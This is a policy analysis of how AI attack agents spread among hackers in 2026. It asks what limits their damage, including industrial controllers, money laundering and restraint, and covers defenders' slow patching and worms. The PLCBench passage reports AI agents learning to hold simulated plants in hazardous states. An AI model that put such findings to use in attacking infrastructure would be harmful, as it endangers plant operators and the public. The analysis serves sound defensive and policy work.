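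Evidence from three servers can't show that experience generally slows adoption, but there is a historical parallel. In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), the political scientist Michael Horowitz argues that a military innovation spreads slowly when it costs a lot or requires deep organisational change. Few navies acquired aircraft carriers, which required both money and reorganisation. Suicide bombing cost very little, yet some older militant groups with well-practised methods never took it up, while newer groups did. Attack frameworks are also cheap, so on this theory the slowest adopters should be organisations with successful routines, strict chains of approval or specialists whose status depends on the old methods.

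That description fits many intelligence agencies, and spies have another reason for caution because current frameworks generate a lot of detectable activity on a victim's network. But some state-aligned groups adopted ARTEX early. The group behind the ConnectWise attack used it in October, as did Vapor Panda, the China-based group whose more than 200 targets included foreign ministries on several continents. The theory may apply better to agencies that plan each operation separately than to groups that search widely for any way in. Observers would also struggle to distinguish an agency that avoids agents from one that has made them harder to detect.

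### How long the lag lasted

The estimated delay before attackers adopted AI agents varies greatly with the starting date chosen. The table uses the NCSC's date of September 2026 for the start of the general rise.

| Starting point | End point | Delay |
|---|---|---|
| Agents do most of the work in a state espionage campaign, September 2025 | General rise in attacks, September 2026 | About 12 months |
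| First reported misuse of HexStrike, September 2025 | General rise in attacks, September 2026 | About 12 months |
| A model first completes AISI's simulated corporate network, April 2026 | General rise in attacks, September 2026 | About 5 months |
| Release of ARTEX, July 2026 | First known misuse, August 2026 | A few weeks |
| Release of ARTEX, July 2026 | More than 900 new consoles a week, October 2026 | About 3 months |

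In an assessment of the period to 2027, the NCSC judged it highly likely that AI tools would enable a wider range of state and non-state attackers to break into systems. The forecast was right, and ARTEX spread within a single season, a small part of that period.

Counting from when models became capable, the premise was correct for between five months and a year. Reluctance to adopt may explain only part of that time. Criminals could not download the model that completed AISI's network in April, and open-weight models were about four to seven months behind the best closed ones. That lag would put a comparable open-weight model between August and November 2026, which is when the rise took place. The match could be a coincidence, since many of the autumn's attacks exploited simple weaknesses that older models could also have found. But it suggests that attackers may have been waiting for much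 of the delay for a model that was good enough and cheap enough.

The next delay in adoption could be shorter. ARTEX connects to outside models, so an operator who runs it can switch to a better model by changing a setting. Thousands of people have now learned to use such a framework and, in some cases, to make money with it. If the gap between closed and open-weight models stays the same, it will delay these operators more than their own habits will. Gangs that have never tried an agent, and agencies that need secrecy, may still take years to adopt these tools.

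## What lies between an intrusion and serious damage

AI attack frameworks had spread to thousands of machines by November 2026, but governments reported only modest damage. Agencies in Switzerland, Britain and India described compromised computers, fraudulent payments and some downtime, but no failure of power or water supplies. One explanation is the argument's fourth premise, that serious damage takes more than an intrusion. Attackers have to want to do harm on that scale. Saboteurs also have to know how the machinery works and overcome the devices and people that protect it, while thieves have to turn their access into money they can keep.

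### Making machinery fail

Power stations, factories and cold stores run their machines with small industrial computers called programmable logic controllers (PLCs). A PLC repeatedly reads its sensors, works out a response and sends commands to motors, valves or heaters. At the food wholesaler, a PLC might switch on a compressor whenever the warehouse gets too warm. To spoil the stock, an intruder would have to know the site and also find out which of the PLC's stored values controls the compressor.

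Safety devices can limit the harm even if the intruder knows all this. A relief valve opens when the pressure in a tank gets too high, whatever the PLC commands, and a protective relay disconnects a power line that carries too much current. Staff can also turn off the automatic controls and run the equipment by hand.

Rebecca Slayton of Cornell University explains in the Belfer Center's *Why Cyber Operations Do Not Always Favor the Offense* (2017) that knowledge of an industrial plant is hard to steal because engineers pass much of it on to each other without writing it down. An attacker can't get that knowledge from a computer and may need spies on site.

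Slayton's main example is Stuxnet, a worm that the United States and Israel used to sabotage Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. According to the Carnegie Endowment, it destroyed perhaps as many as a thousand centrifuges, the fast-spinning machines that enrich uranium. Forensic evidence cited in Maschmeyer's *The Subversive Trilemma* (2021) indicates that Stuxnet took five years to develop. Yet Slayton estimates that it set Iran's nuclear programme back by less than three months and probably cost the attackers far more than it cost Iran.

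The political scientist Jon Lindsay used the same case in *Stuxnet and the Limits of Cyber Warfare* (2013) to argue that turning an intrusion into a weapon was so complex that it slightly favoured strong states, contrary to the idea that cyberattacks let weak states threaten them. In *A Cyber Disagreement* (2014), an exchange with Lucas Kello, Lindsay adds that the US government had reportedly authorised $300 million for joint covert projects against Iran's nuclear programme. That sum may have paid for more than Stuxnet, but it didn't include the expertise that the intelligence agencies already had. Iran, meanwhile, had neglected simple precautions such as changing default passwords. Kello thinks Lindsay misses the main danger, which is that cyberweapons widen the range of harm states can do without going to war.

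Lindsay also points out that Stuxnet made enrichment less efficient instead of causing a catastrophic breakdown. The attack relied on secrecy, and a dramatic failure would have made the Iranians look for a cause. Attackers who don't mind discovery could settle for a cruder effect that takes less preparation, so Stuxnet is a poor guide to them.

Sandworm, a hacking group that investigators attribute to Russian military intelligence, aimed for more visible effects in Ukraine. According to Maschmeyer, it began sending deceptive emails to employees of energy companies in May 2014. It needed about five months to reach the systems that control physical equipment and another 14 to learn how to operate them. On 23 December 2015, it disconnected about 30 substations, flooded the companies' phone lines and then wiped their computers. Staff switched to manual control and restored power within six hours.

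A year later, Sandworm attacked a substation near Kyiv with malware that could in theory have disabled protective relays and caused lasting damage. The attempt to disable the relays failed because the attackers had overlooked how the control system handled network addresses. The grid company had learned from the first attack and restored power even sooner.

| Operation | Preparation | Effect | What limited the harm |
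|---|---|---|---|
| Stuxnet, Iran | About 5 years | Destroyed up to about 1,000 centrifuges | Attackers held back to stay hidden |
| Ukraine's election commission, 2014 | 2 to 3 months | Disrupted its computers for up to 20 hours | Staff restored backups before the vote |
| Power grid in western Ukraine, 2015 | 19 months | Cut off 230,000 people for 6 hours | Manual control |
| Power grid in Kyiv, 2016 | 31 months | Cut off part of the city for 75 minutes | Attackers' mistake and manual control |

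The preparation times may overstate the work involved. Both grid attacks came in the days before Christmas, so Sandworm may have been ready earlier and waited. The outages were short because staff could still run the old Soviet-era plants by hand. A newer plant with more automation and fewer employees might take much longer to recover.

### Speed, intensity and control

Maschmeyer uses the Ukrainian cases to support a more general theory that improving a covert cyber operation's speed, intensity or control tends to make the other two worse. Speed is how soon an operation produces its effects. Intensity combines how badly it affects each target with how many targets it affects. Control is how reliably the attackers can make the target's systems do what they want and nothing else.

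The trade-off arises because attackers work through somebody else's machines and can lose them as soon as the owner notices. If they hurry, they have less time to study the target and they make more mistakes. If they affect more machines, more people have a chance to notice. Keeping firm control takes more study and usually means leaving some targets alone. Sandworm, for example, spent an extra year preparing a more destructive attack on the grid, and then lost control of it through an error. The NotPetya worm of 2017 took only six months to prepare and it spread very widely, but its makers could not control where it went.

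Healey (2022), in *Cyber Operations and Maschmeyer's "Subversion Trilemma"*, accepts that these trade-offs exist but doubts that they keep damage small. One operation can reach many victims if they all use the same product. Russian intruders, for example, gained access to 18,000 organisations through the software company SolarWinds. The damage from many smaller attacks can also add up, and a study of individual operations will miss this. Some attackers also care little about secrecy. Chinese teams that broke into more than 30,000 Microsoft Exchange email servers ignored secrecy to gain speed and impact. In a reply, Maschmeyer (2022) maintains that cyber operations tend to become less effective as the attackers' goals become more important and urgent.

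The theory compares operations with everything else held equal, including the attackers' skill. AI agents could have the same effect as adding many competent workers to a team, which could then study a target faster without making more mistakes and might improve all three qualities at once. Maschmeyer's test is whether any operation scores high on all three, and none of the attacks reported in autumn 2026 clearly did. They were fast and reached many targets, but usually did limited harm to each.

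In April 2026, Maschmeyer said his scepticism about AI's value to states would hold if both sides keep adopting AI, defenders patch the vulnerabilities it finds, and AI development doesn't change direction fundamentally. He based his scepticism partly on the claim that language models struggle to produce original work. That claim looks weaker now that models have designed their own experiments and tools to get through AISI's Zero Energy network.

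Past operations were slow partly for reasons unrelated to skill. An article on War on the Rocks, a defence website, attributes US Cyber Command's slow pace to its organisation, which was built for patient intelligence work. Better AI agents would not remove that delay unless commanders also changed how they approve operations.

### AI agents on industrial controllers

If Sandworm really needed 14 months to learn how to operate the grid's equipment, that was the longest part of its preparation, and it is the part that AI agents seem most likely to shorten. *PLCBench* (Zhou, Zheng et al., 2026) tested this by connecting four commercial PLCs to four simulated plants, such as a heated vessel and a set of linked tanks. Agents received a controller's network address, a description of the plant, live readings from it and a harmful goal, but they had to work out how to communicate with the controller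 and which of its stored values affected the plant. To succeed, an agent had to keep the plant in a hazardous state for 30 seconds.

Five AI models tried each of the 16 combinations three times, and 75 of the 240 runs succeeded. GPT-5.5 succeeded in 38 of its 48 runs, including at least one on every combination. The next best model, Gemini 3.5 Flash, succeeded in 15. The average run lasted about half an hour.

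The failures fell into two main groups. In 98 runs the agent never read valid data from the controller, usually because it could not work out an unfamiliar manufacturer's protocol. In another 62 it changed a relevant value but could not keep the plant in the required state, often because the automatic controls counteracted the change. GPT-5.5 rarely had the second problem, succeeding in 38 of the 40 runs in which it changed a relevant value.

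The simulated plants had protective logic, but it guarded mainly against extremes. In one, the hazardous range began at 130°C and the emergency cut-out acted only above 135°C. In another, the controller adjusted the flow when a tank was overfull but did not adjust the heater. Real plants can have similar gaps, though many also have independent safety devices that a PLC cannot override.

Zhou and colleagues conclude that attackers no longer need complete knowledge of a site in advance, because a capable agent can learn part of it by trying things and watching what happens. In a matched comparison, the success rate after a relevant change rose from 44 to 64 per cent with more detailed readings. This weakens Slayton's point about unwritten knowledge, since an agent may be able to infer how a process behaves without asking the engineers who run it.

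However, a few simulated tanks are much simpler than a power grid. The agents started with access to the controller, the laboratory set-up deliberately allowed changes, and no operator responded. Zhou and colleagues did not test whether equipment would break. Trial and error is also riskier for an attacker on a working plant, where a strange reading could bring an engineer to the control room.

Reaching the controller is a separate problem. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that GPT-5.5 failed to complete AISI's Cooling Tower. Mythos Preview later completed it in some attempts. In *Inside the Dragos OT CTF 2025*, the company Alias Robotics reports that its own AI software solved 32 of 34 challenges in an industrial security contest without human help. Contest puzzles are weaker evidence than PLCBench because solving one doesn't require an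 agent to hold a physical process in a dangerous state.

The table separates the obstacles that depend on skill from those that depend on the physical world.

| Obstacle | What it depends on | What capable agents could change |
|---|---|---|
| Learning an unfamiliar control system | Scarce skill | Much less time, at least on simple plants |
| Avoiding mistakes like the one in Kyiv | Skill and testing | Unclear. Agents can test more, but sometimes invent results |
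| Unwritten knowledge of one site | Access to people or live readings | Some of it, by experiment |
| Staff who switch to manual control | The victim's equipment and workforce | Little at a single site |
| Independent safety devices | Physical design | Little, if no computer can override them |

Even if agents removed every obstacle that depends on skill, manual control would still shorten many outages. Suppose agents cut the preparation for an attack like the one in 2015 from 19 months to one. Sandworm could then prepare 19 attacks in 19 months and launch them together, cutting off power to about 4.4 million people, or roughly a tenth of Ukraine's population. Each power company has its own staff, so most places might still get their power back within hours. Recovery would take far longer if the companies shared repair crews, or if the attack destroyed equipment. Manual switching can't make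 up for a burned-out transformer, and a large one can take more than a year to replace.

### Turning access into money

Criminals need to get paid, which seldom requires damaging machinery. A bank that discovers a fraudulent transfer can ask the receiving bank to freeze the money, so thieves quickly move it through the accounts of other people, known as money mules, then withdraw it as cash or convert it into cryptocurrency. Ransomware gangs usually receive cryptocurrency directly, but anyone can inspect most of those payments on a public ledger, so the gangs have to hide where the money came from before an exchange will convert it into ordinary currency.

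The theft from Bangladesh's central bank in February 2016 shows how much money thieves can fail to collect even after breaking into a bank's systems. They ordered transfers of almost $1 billion from the bank's account in New York. Banks blocked most of the orders, and $20 million came back from Sri Lanka after a bank queried a misspelt name. The thieves got away with $81 million, less than a tenth of what they had requested, and moved much of it through casinos in the Philippines.

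AI agents have sped up the first part of such thefts. In November 2026, India's national response team, CERT-In, warned that AI-assisted attacks had led to unauthorised payments at financial firms and at companies that handle payments for others. According to The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026), the attackers changed business records or approval arrangements, and the victims' ordinary payment systems then sent the money without raising an alert. In one campaign, agents cut the time between the break-in and the final effect from days to a few hours.

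India's cybercrime centre described unauthorised transactions worth several crore rupees (one crore is 10 million), or at least a few hundred thousand US dollars. CERT-In did not give a total, and neither agency's warning shows how much the thieves kept. Moving quickly probably helps the thieves, because the bank has less time to stop a payment.

The need to launder money could still limit how much a gang earns. Suppose a gang controls 50 mule accounts and can move $5,000 a day through each before a bank becomes suspicious. It can launder $250,000 a day, so it would need 40 days to move $10 million that an AI agent stole in one afternoon. Agents could help recruit mules and forge documents, but each account still has to pass a bank's checks.

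Difficulty spending ransom money limits a gang's profits more than its victims' losses. A hospital with encrypted records suffers the same disruption whether or not the criminals can spend the ransom. Over time, poor profits might discourage gangs from attacking, but they wouldn't deter a government or political group that wants to cause damage for its own sake.

### Reasons to hold back

Most people who could cause serious harm choose not to. Lindsay compares cyberattacks to box cutters, which almost anyone can buy but which became weapons of mass murder only when terrorists had a reason to use them that way. On this view, we learn more by asking who would benefit from an attack than by finding out what an attacker could do.

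States often hold back because they fear retaliation. The Cato Institute cites US cyber operations against North Korea's missile programme, which did not stop the programme but demonstrated American capability without causing escalation. Cyberweapons also make poor threats, because a government that reveals which weakness it plans to exploit gives its opponent a chance to repair it.

This restraint depends on circumstances. Healey warned in 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, that states with more to lose might take greater risks, and that conclusions from calmer times might not hold. Maschmeyer expects AI to calm conflict between states, but he allows that some governments may gamble on a single dramatic strike if ordinary operations get harder. The SANS Institute, which trains security specialists, describes an attempt by pro-Russian hackers to disable a thermal power plant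 in western Sweden in spring 2025, which failed, but evidently not because the hackers held back.

Criminals have different reasons for restraint. They need victims who can still pay, and a blackout would attract far more attention from police and intelligence agencies than an encrypted payroll system. But a gang can misjudge what will attract attention, and an AI agent that attacks hundreds of organisations may hit a hospital or water company that nobody chose to target.

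Cheap tools could also weaken restraint as a safeguard by giving more people the ability to do harm. Suppose 10,000 people are skilled enough to sabotage a water plant and one in 1,000 of them wants to. That makes ten potential attackers. If AI agents gave a million people the same ability and the proportion stayed the same, there would be 1,000.

### What attackers disrupted in autumn 2026

The Swiss cases come closest to testing the fourth premise, because some of the victims ran essential services. *Switzerland confirms first AI agent cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (Constantin, 2026) reports that three of the country's first five confirmed agent attacks targeted operators of critical infrastructure, a category that covers electricity, drinking water and telecommunications. Two of the three succeeded, but Florian Schütz, who directs the national cybersecurity agency, said there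 were no major outages.

The Swiss NCSC's advisory, *Cyberattacks involving AI agents* (2026), states that the attackers compromised the victims' IT systems but doesn't mention machinery. A break-in at a water company might give an intruder control of the pumps or only of somebody's email, and the agency has not named the victims. The attackers may have wanted only data, or failed to get any further. All five reports had arrived within a few days, so some of the attacks may have been at an early stage. The cases are good evidence that an intrusion doesn't automatically stop an essential service, but not that the intruders couldn't have stopped one.

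Britain saw slightly more disruption. According to The Hacker News, the British agency reported that some AI-assisted attacks caused downtime on internet-facing services, while others gave attackers a foothold for further activity by agents.

Much larger disruptions that November had other causes. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes...* (2026) that failures between 11 and 17 November hit Microsoft 365, JPMorgan Chase, Apple and the US National Security Agency. A network fault at the Federal Aviation Administration led to the longest nationwide grounding of flights in 25 years. The government and the companies found no evidence that the outages were connected or caused by a cyberattack, so they don't count against the fourth premise.

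AI can also cause disruption indirectly. Organisations were hurrying to patch vulnerabilities that AI had found, and hurried patches can break things. The US director of national intelligence attributed the National Security Agency's outage to such patching. The grounded flights show that the failure of one shared system can spread widely, whatever its cause.

### When the victim stops the machinery

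The attack on Colonial Pipeline in May 2021 is the best-known case of hackers causing physical disruption that did not require them to understand the physical process. The company's pipeline carried almost half the fuel used on the US East Coast. Criminals using ransomware from the DarkSide group encrypted some of the company's office systems, but there was no sign that they had taken control of the pipeline. Colonial shut the pipeline down itself because it feared the attack might spread to the control systems.

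The pipeline stayed shut for about five days, roughly 20 times as long as the 2015 blackout in Ukraine. The attackers did not need to learn how its pumps or valves worked, and manual control was little help while the company did not know which of its systems it could trust. AI agents can already carry out most steps of an attack on office computers, so they do not need to get better at operating machinery to cause physical disruption this way.

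The financial and motivational obstacles existed in this case, but they did not prevent the damage. Colonial paid about $4.4 million in cryptocurrency, and the US Justice Department recovered roughly half of it a month later. After the fuel had stopped flowing, DarkSide announced that it had wanted to make money, not cause problems for society, and promised to check its partners' targets more carefully.

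Few companies are as hard to replace as Colonial. Drivers on the East Coast who feared a shortage rushed to fill their tanks, and thousands of filling stations ran out of fuel. The fourth premise is right that serious damage often depends on further human acts, but people who aren't on the attackers' side can perform them, as these drivers did.

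## How slowly defenders respond and repair

The argument's fifth premise is that defenders use any delay to repair weaknesses and prepare for attacks. But most defenders are lawful organisations of the kind that Narayanan and Kapoor describe as slow to change, and the same things that delay a hospital's use of AI can also delay its security updates. Although slow change supports the argument when it holds back attackers, it makes the damage worse when it holds back their victims.

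### Whether AI favours defenders

Narayanan and Kapoor are optimistic because automated tools for finding vulnerabilities have historically helped defenders more than attackers. A software company can run such a tool on its own code and fix the flaws it finds before selling the product, so attackers never get to exploit them. AI can do the same work. Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* describes a US government contest in August 2025 in which seven teams' systems found 54 vulnerabilities in four hours of computing time.

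In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do, and concluded that no single answer covers them all. Defenders decide which systems to run and can watch their own networks, while attackers choose whom to strike and when, and may need to succeed only once. Lohn lists defenders' greater bureaucracy and need for reliability as advantages for attackers, and both also cause slow diffusion. A gang can tolerate an agent that fails at 19 out of 20 companies, but a company can't tolerate security software that locks out its customers one day in 20.

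The balance also depends on how much both sides invest. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (Murphy and Stone, 2025) cites a finding by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe that extra investment tends to help attackers when both sides spend little and defenders when both spend a lot. For example, suppose a program has 100 flaws, each side independently finds the same share of them, and the defender repairs every flaw it finds. If that share rises from 10% to 50%, the expected number of flaws that the attacker finds and the defender misses rises from 9 to 25. If the share then rises to 90%, the number falls back to 9.

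| Share of flaws that each side finds | Chance that the attacker has at least one unrepaired flaw |
|---|---|
| 1% | 63% |
| 10% | More than 99% |
| 99% | 63% |
| 99.9% | 10% |

Better tools for finding flaws help the attacker at first, because the defender still misses most of those the attacker finds. They help the defender only when hardly any flaws remain. The maker of a popular web browser might remove nearly all of the browser's flaws, because it has the money and controls the code.

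Murphy and Stone think this debate has little relevance to most companies, because it assumes that defenders respond to a growing threat. They write about "trailing-edge organizations", which depend on old software, employ few security staff and install patches late. Such neglect used to be fairly safe, but cheaper attacks make it much riskier.

The British government figures they cite suggest that such organisations are common. Only 32 per cent of UK businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, 40 per cent used two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password, and 19 per cent had given any staff security training in the past year. Companies tend to spend more on security after a successful attack, but Murphy and Stone warned that if many were attacked at once, they would all compete for the same few specialists.

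### The days between an exploit and a patch

A simple model shows how faster attackers can harm a company that is no slower than before. A system is exposed from the day a working exploit exists until the day its owner installs the patch. Counting from the day the software maker publishes the patch:

days of exposure = *P* − *E*

where *P* is the day the owner installs the patch and *E* is the day the exploit first exists. If the patch comes first, the exposure is zero.

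Murphy and Stone cite 2017 RAND Corporation research which found that turning a vulnerability into an exploit took about three weeks on average. If an exploit takes 20 days to develop and the owner patches on day 30, the system is exposed for ten days. If an AI agent can develop it in one day, the exposure rises to 29 days.

| Owner installs the patch on | Exposure if the exploit takes 20 days | Exposure if the exploit takes 1 day |
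|---|---|---|
| Day 7 | None | 6 days |
| Day 14 | None | 13 days |
| Day 30 | 10 days | 29 days |
| Day 60 | 40 days | 59 days |

In this model, companies that patch within two weeks used to be completely safe but no longer are. A company that patches on day 30 would have to patch by day 11 to bring its exposure back to its former level.

Leaving a system exposed for longer is more dangerous when attackers can try more systems. Suppose an exposed system has a 2 per cent chance of being attacked successfully each day. The total risk is 18 per cent over ten days and 44 per cent over 29 days. If AI agents let attackers try twice as many systems, so that the daily chance is 4 per cent, the risk over 29 days is 69 per cent.

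The exploit_agent framework that Google reported in November 2026 works from published patches, so it automates the race to exploit a flaw before defenders install the fix. According to Riley, Google thinks attackers may find this more efficient than looking for zero-days, since a patch gives a model a limited amount of code to examine. After two vulnerabilities in PaperCut's print management servers were disclosed, security researchers used language models to produce working exploits within a day. Four days after the disclosure, a campaign that probably used AI-written exploits hit hundreds of organisations. In one of them, the attackers gained control of the network within minutes.

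These examples don't establish a new average. *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026) reports that some AI-generated exploits failed and that Google did not disclose how many organisations exploit_agent successfully attacked.

Sometimes defenders have no time to patch. Attackers were using the PaperCut flaws before the disclosure, so *E* was negative and even an immediate update would have come too late for some victims. ComplianceHub.wiki (2026) describes a flaw in N-able's remote management software that became public on 2 August. A ransomware group was deploying its malware the same day, and US federal agencies had until 6 August to fix the flaw. An agency could have met that deadline and still been exposed for four days. Attackers can prepare an exploit in advance without AI, so the speed of this attack is not by itself evidence that they used it.

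Defenders used to have more time to install patches. Microsoft released a patch for the flaw used in the 2017 WannaCry attack about a month before exploit code became public and two months before the attack. A company that took 30 days to install it was safe. If exploit code had appeared one day after the patch, the same company would have been exposed for 29 days.

### Why repairs take so long

In 2017, intruders stole records on about 148 million people from the credit-reporting company Equifax through a software flaw it had been warned about. The developers of the program announced the serious flaw on 6 March, and the US Department of Homeland Security alerted Equifax. Its staff finished patching within days but missed one old web application. The attackers got in through that application on 13 May, and Equifax did not notice them until late July.

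Auditors had told Equifax years earlier to automate its patching and keep an accurate inventory of its equipment, but according to Murphy and Stone, the company did not act on this advice. In the exposure model, *P* is the day on which a company patches its last vulnerable machine, which can be months after it patches most of them. AI agents are more likely than people to find that last machine. Martin reports that Britain's NCSC describes their searches as exhaustive and warns that they can find a forgotten key in minutes, when it might once have gone unnoticed for years.

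AI could have helped Equifax too, by identifying the old application without relying on anyone's memory. Murphy and Stone also expect AI to help companies check new code, write patches and recognise suspicious traffic. But writing patches seldom delays repairs. Google's Project Zero team gave software makers 90 days, or slightly longer in some cases, to fix the flaws it reported, and they fixed 96.9 per cent in time. Many attacks succeed long after a fix is available, because customers haven't installed it.

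Some customers can't install a security fix until their supplier adds it to the product they use. Heartbleed, a flaw discovered in 2014 in widely used encryption software, had a simple fix. But the software was also part of other companies' products, including industrial control systems and firewalls. Those companies had to add the fix to each product, test it and distribute an update, which took weeks. Customers whose supplier had gone out of business never received an update.

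As with attacks, the steps that AI doesn't speed up limit how much faster repairs can get. Suppose a company takes 30 days to patch a flaw: three to find the affected machines, 20 to test the patch and get approval, and seven to install it. If AI makes the first and last steps ten times faster, the company still needs 21 days. If an exploit exists on day 1, the company is exposed for the remaining 20 days.

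Adopting the same AI model may help an attacker sooner than a defender, even if the model is equally good at both jobs. A gang can remove an approval step whenever it likes, but a company that does so may break its own systems. This happened at the National Security Agency in November, when hurried patching caused an outage.

Owners can also end the exposure by disconnecting a system, but then nobody can use it, even if no attacker has broken in. On 21 October, governments in Europe took websites offline after researchers used AI to find long-hidden vulnerabilities in the programming language PHP, according to Claims Journal's *Overwhelmed Cyber Firms Turn Away Hack Victims as AI-Powered Attacks Surge* (2026).

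Schneier on Security suggests that networks could eventually repair themselves, with AI agents finding and fixing flaws in running software without waiting for the manufacturer. The essay calls this speculation. Customers who write their own patches might introduce new faults or make the software incompatible with other products, and it is unclear who would be liable.

### After attackers get in

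Patching does not remove intruders who are already inside. Defenders have to find them and cut off their access before they spread to other systems. Intruders took an average of 29 minutes to start spreading in 2025, a measure CrowdStrike calls breakout time. The quickest breakout took 27 seconds, according to MalwareTech, and the attackers were copying data within four minutes. Slow defenders have this problem whether or not AI made the attackers faster.

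The best-known recent example is the attack on ConnectWise customers in October 2026. Microsoft's *AI-driven, large-scale nation-state campaign using ARTEX enables supply chain compromise* (2026) attributes it to a group called Storm-0940, which used ARTEX to speed up the attack. The group abused an application's credentials, rather than a person's, to get into customers' Microsoft 365 environments. Antipov (2026), in *Трёх часов хватило до захвата облака. Microsoft раскрыла операцию Storm-0940*, reports that taking over the cloud environment took three hours. The FBI gives a similar figure for ARTEX, but both figures may come from the same case.

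Storm-0940's three hours cover more of the attack than the 29-minute breakout time. Breakout time ends when the intruder reaches a second machine or gains higher privileges, and many intruders are still far from their goal at that point. After three hours, Storm-0940 had privileged access to a cloud service.

Companies are often slow to respond to an attack. An analyst has to check the alert and declare an incident, other people review it, and then somebody has to remove the attacker. MalwareTech's Marcus Hutchins writes that the process can take days, partly because the team that receives the alerts often has no authority to act on them. Companies also hesitate to change stolen passwords because doing so may interrupt the service that uses them. If a stolen password still works, the attacker can use it to get back in after being removed.

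Suppose intruders enter the food wholesaler's network at two o'clock on a Saturday morning. The security software raises an alert immediately, and an analyst confirms it 15 minutes later. A manager must approve shutting down the ordering system but doesn't answer the phone until seven, five hours after the intruders got in. An AI agent that confirmed the alert in one minute would not have saved any time, because the shutdown would still have had to wait for the manager.

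The wholesaler could let the analyst, or a piece of software, disconnect the system without asking, but false alarms would then sometimes stop supermarkets' orders. David Chismon, the NCSC's chief technology officer for architecture, expects AI to favour attackers in the short term because autonomous defences are not yet mature enough to rely on.

### When the specialists have no time

Companies that can't deal with an intrusion themselves call incident responders, who investigate break-ins and help restore systems. The autumn rise in attacks left many response firms with no spare capacity. For the article in Claims Journal, Reuters surveyed 16 incident response, technology and insurance firms. Most reported sharp increases in breaches in October, and many put the rise at 30 to 100 per cent. On 29 October, the day thieves stole $6 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance, the Israeli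 firm Sygnia turned away as many victims as it had from January to June.

The survey is stronger evidence than one consultant's experience over a weekend, but the firms used different baselines and many of them sell protection against such attacks. Not all of them saw a surge. Sophos and Huntress had about as many incidents as in October 2025, though Sophos billed 23 per cent more hours, which suggests that its average incident took more work. Rapid7's total rose by 41 per cent, but the number of severe incidents stayed level.

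Even a moderate rise in attacks can leave a small profession unable to keep up. If a region's responders can handle 100 cases a month, they can help everyone when they receive 95. If cases rise to 130 a month, the backlog grows by 30 victims each month and reaches 90 after three months.

Each attack does more damage when victims have to wait for help. In the earlier example of a country with 500 food wholesalers, steady attacks kept about 15 out of action at any time. If a shortage of responders doubles the recovery time, that number rises to about 30, even if the gangs attack no more often.

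The gangs seem to be short of people too. One of the companies that Sygnia turned away agreed to pay a ransom, and the criminals replied, "We are too busy currently. Please wait patiently." This supports the first premise, since the shortage was evidently slowing the gang down. But the delay came after the break-in, and it made the victim wait longer for a way out.

Sabin (2026), in *The humans burning out on AI's cyber frontlines*, describes security staff struggling with attacks, newly found vulnerabilities and false alarms all at once. Jones (2026), in *Agentic attacks, critical flaws fuel demand for incident response*, reports that Palo Alto Networks' researchers think hiring more staff won't be enough and warn that security teams will need structural changes to cope with the workload. Such reorganisation can be slow, as it was for the owners of electrified factories.

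### Precautions that still work

The best counterargument is that most victims could have kept the attackers out. Martin quotes the NCSC's finding from November that "nearly everything the NCSC has seen can be prevented" by following best practice. None of the weaknesses were new. Google's chief threat analyst, John Hultquist, told Matthews that attackers were still mostly exploiting known, unfixed problems, but much faster and on a larger scale.

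Many of these precautions do not depend on reacting quickly. Hutchins gives the example of support staff who log in to ordinary employees' computers with powerful accounts, leaving credentials behind for an intruder to steal. If they used accounts with fewer privileges, an intruder who broke into one of those computers would find much less of use, whether the intruder took 27 seconds or a week. Two-factor authentication likewise makes a stolen password less useful, however fast the thief uses it.

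The NCSC's finding is strong evidence that defenders could limit the damage, but much weaker evidence that they will. The agency has been giving similar advice for years, yet in the British survey only two in five businesses had adopted two-factor authentication. Equifax knew about its weaknesses but still had not fixed them when the attackers broke in.

Current attack frameworks leave obvious traces, which help defenders if someone is on duty to act on them. This advantage may not last, because the NCSC warns that the makers of future frameworks could prioritise stealth.

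### A head start for defenders

AI companies can try to give defenders more time by letting them use the strongest models first. Anthropic did this with Project Glasswing, which gave selected technology companies and other organisations access to Claude Mythos Preview to find and repair vulnerabilities before attackers had a comparable model. Such an advantage might last roughly four to seven months, which is how far AISI estimated open-weight models were behind closed ones.

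A company can complete several 30-day rounds of patching in seven months. But somebody has to find each flaw, the software maker has to fix it, and every customer has to install the patch. A restricted release mainly speeds up finding and fixing flaws. It may make installing patches harder, because a company that used to receive 20 important patches a month might now receive 60.

Publishing those patches also gives attackers information. Once they have analyzed a patch with a framework such as exploit_agent, a flaw that criminals might not have found for years can become dangerous to everyone who hasn't updated. A head start is therefore much more useful for software that updates itself, such as a web browser or a cloud service, than for an old ordering system that a technician has to patch by hand.

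The number of vulnerable machines that had received Project Glasswing's patches by autumn, when attacks rose, would be a better measure of how much safer its users' networks became than the number of flaws it found. The indirect evidence is discouraging. Researchers were still finding long-hidden flaws in PHP in October, six months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, and most of the attacks that the NCSC and Google described exploited weaknesses that defenders already knew how to fix.

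## Attacks that run without an operator

Worms spread without an operator decades before AI agents existed. Their makers don't have to work on them or direct them after release, so worms are the clearest exception to the idea that a shortage of operators limits attacks. A worm's main weakness is that it can't change its methods, and AI agents could remove that weakness. AI agents can also attack without anyone intending it.

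### Four worms that needed no AI

| Worm | Reach | Speed | Estimated losses | What stopped it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Morris, 1988 | About 10% of the internet | Under 24 hours | $100,000 to $10 million | Programmers circulated fixes and sites disconnected |
| Slammer, 2003 | At least 75,000 machines | 90% of vulnerable machines within 10 minutes | No reliable figure | It ran out of vulnerable machines |
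| WannaCry, 2017 | About 230,000 machines encrypted | Most of the damage within 7 hours | About $1 billion | A kill switch |
| NotPetya, 2017 | About 670,000 machines | 65 countries within a day | About $10 billion | It ran out of connected machines |

Robert Tappan Morris, a computer science student at Cornell University, released the first of these. He apparently meant no harm, but the worm kept reinfecting the same machines until they could do little besides run copies of it. Programmers at several universities analyzed it and sent out fixes over the following days.

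Slammer left no time for that. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm*, found that the number of infected machines doubled every 8.5 seconds in the first minute. At that rate:

infected machines after *t* seconds = 2^(*t*/8.5)

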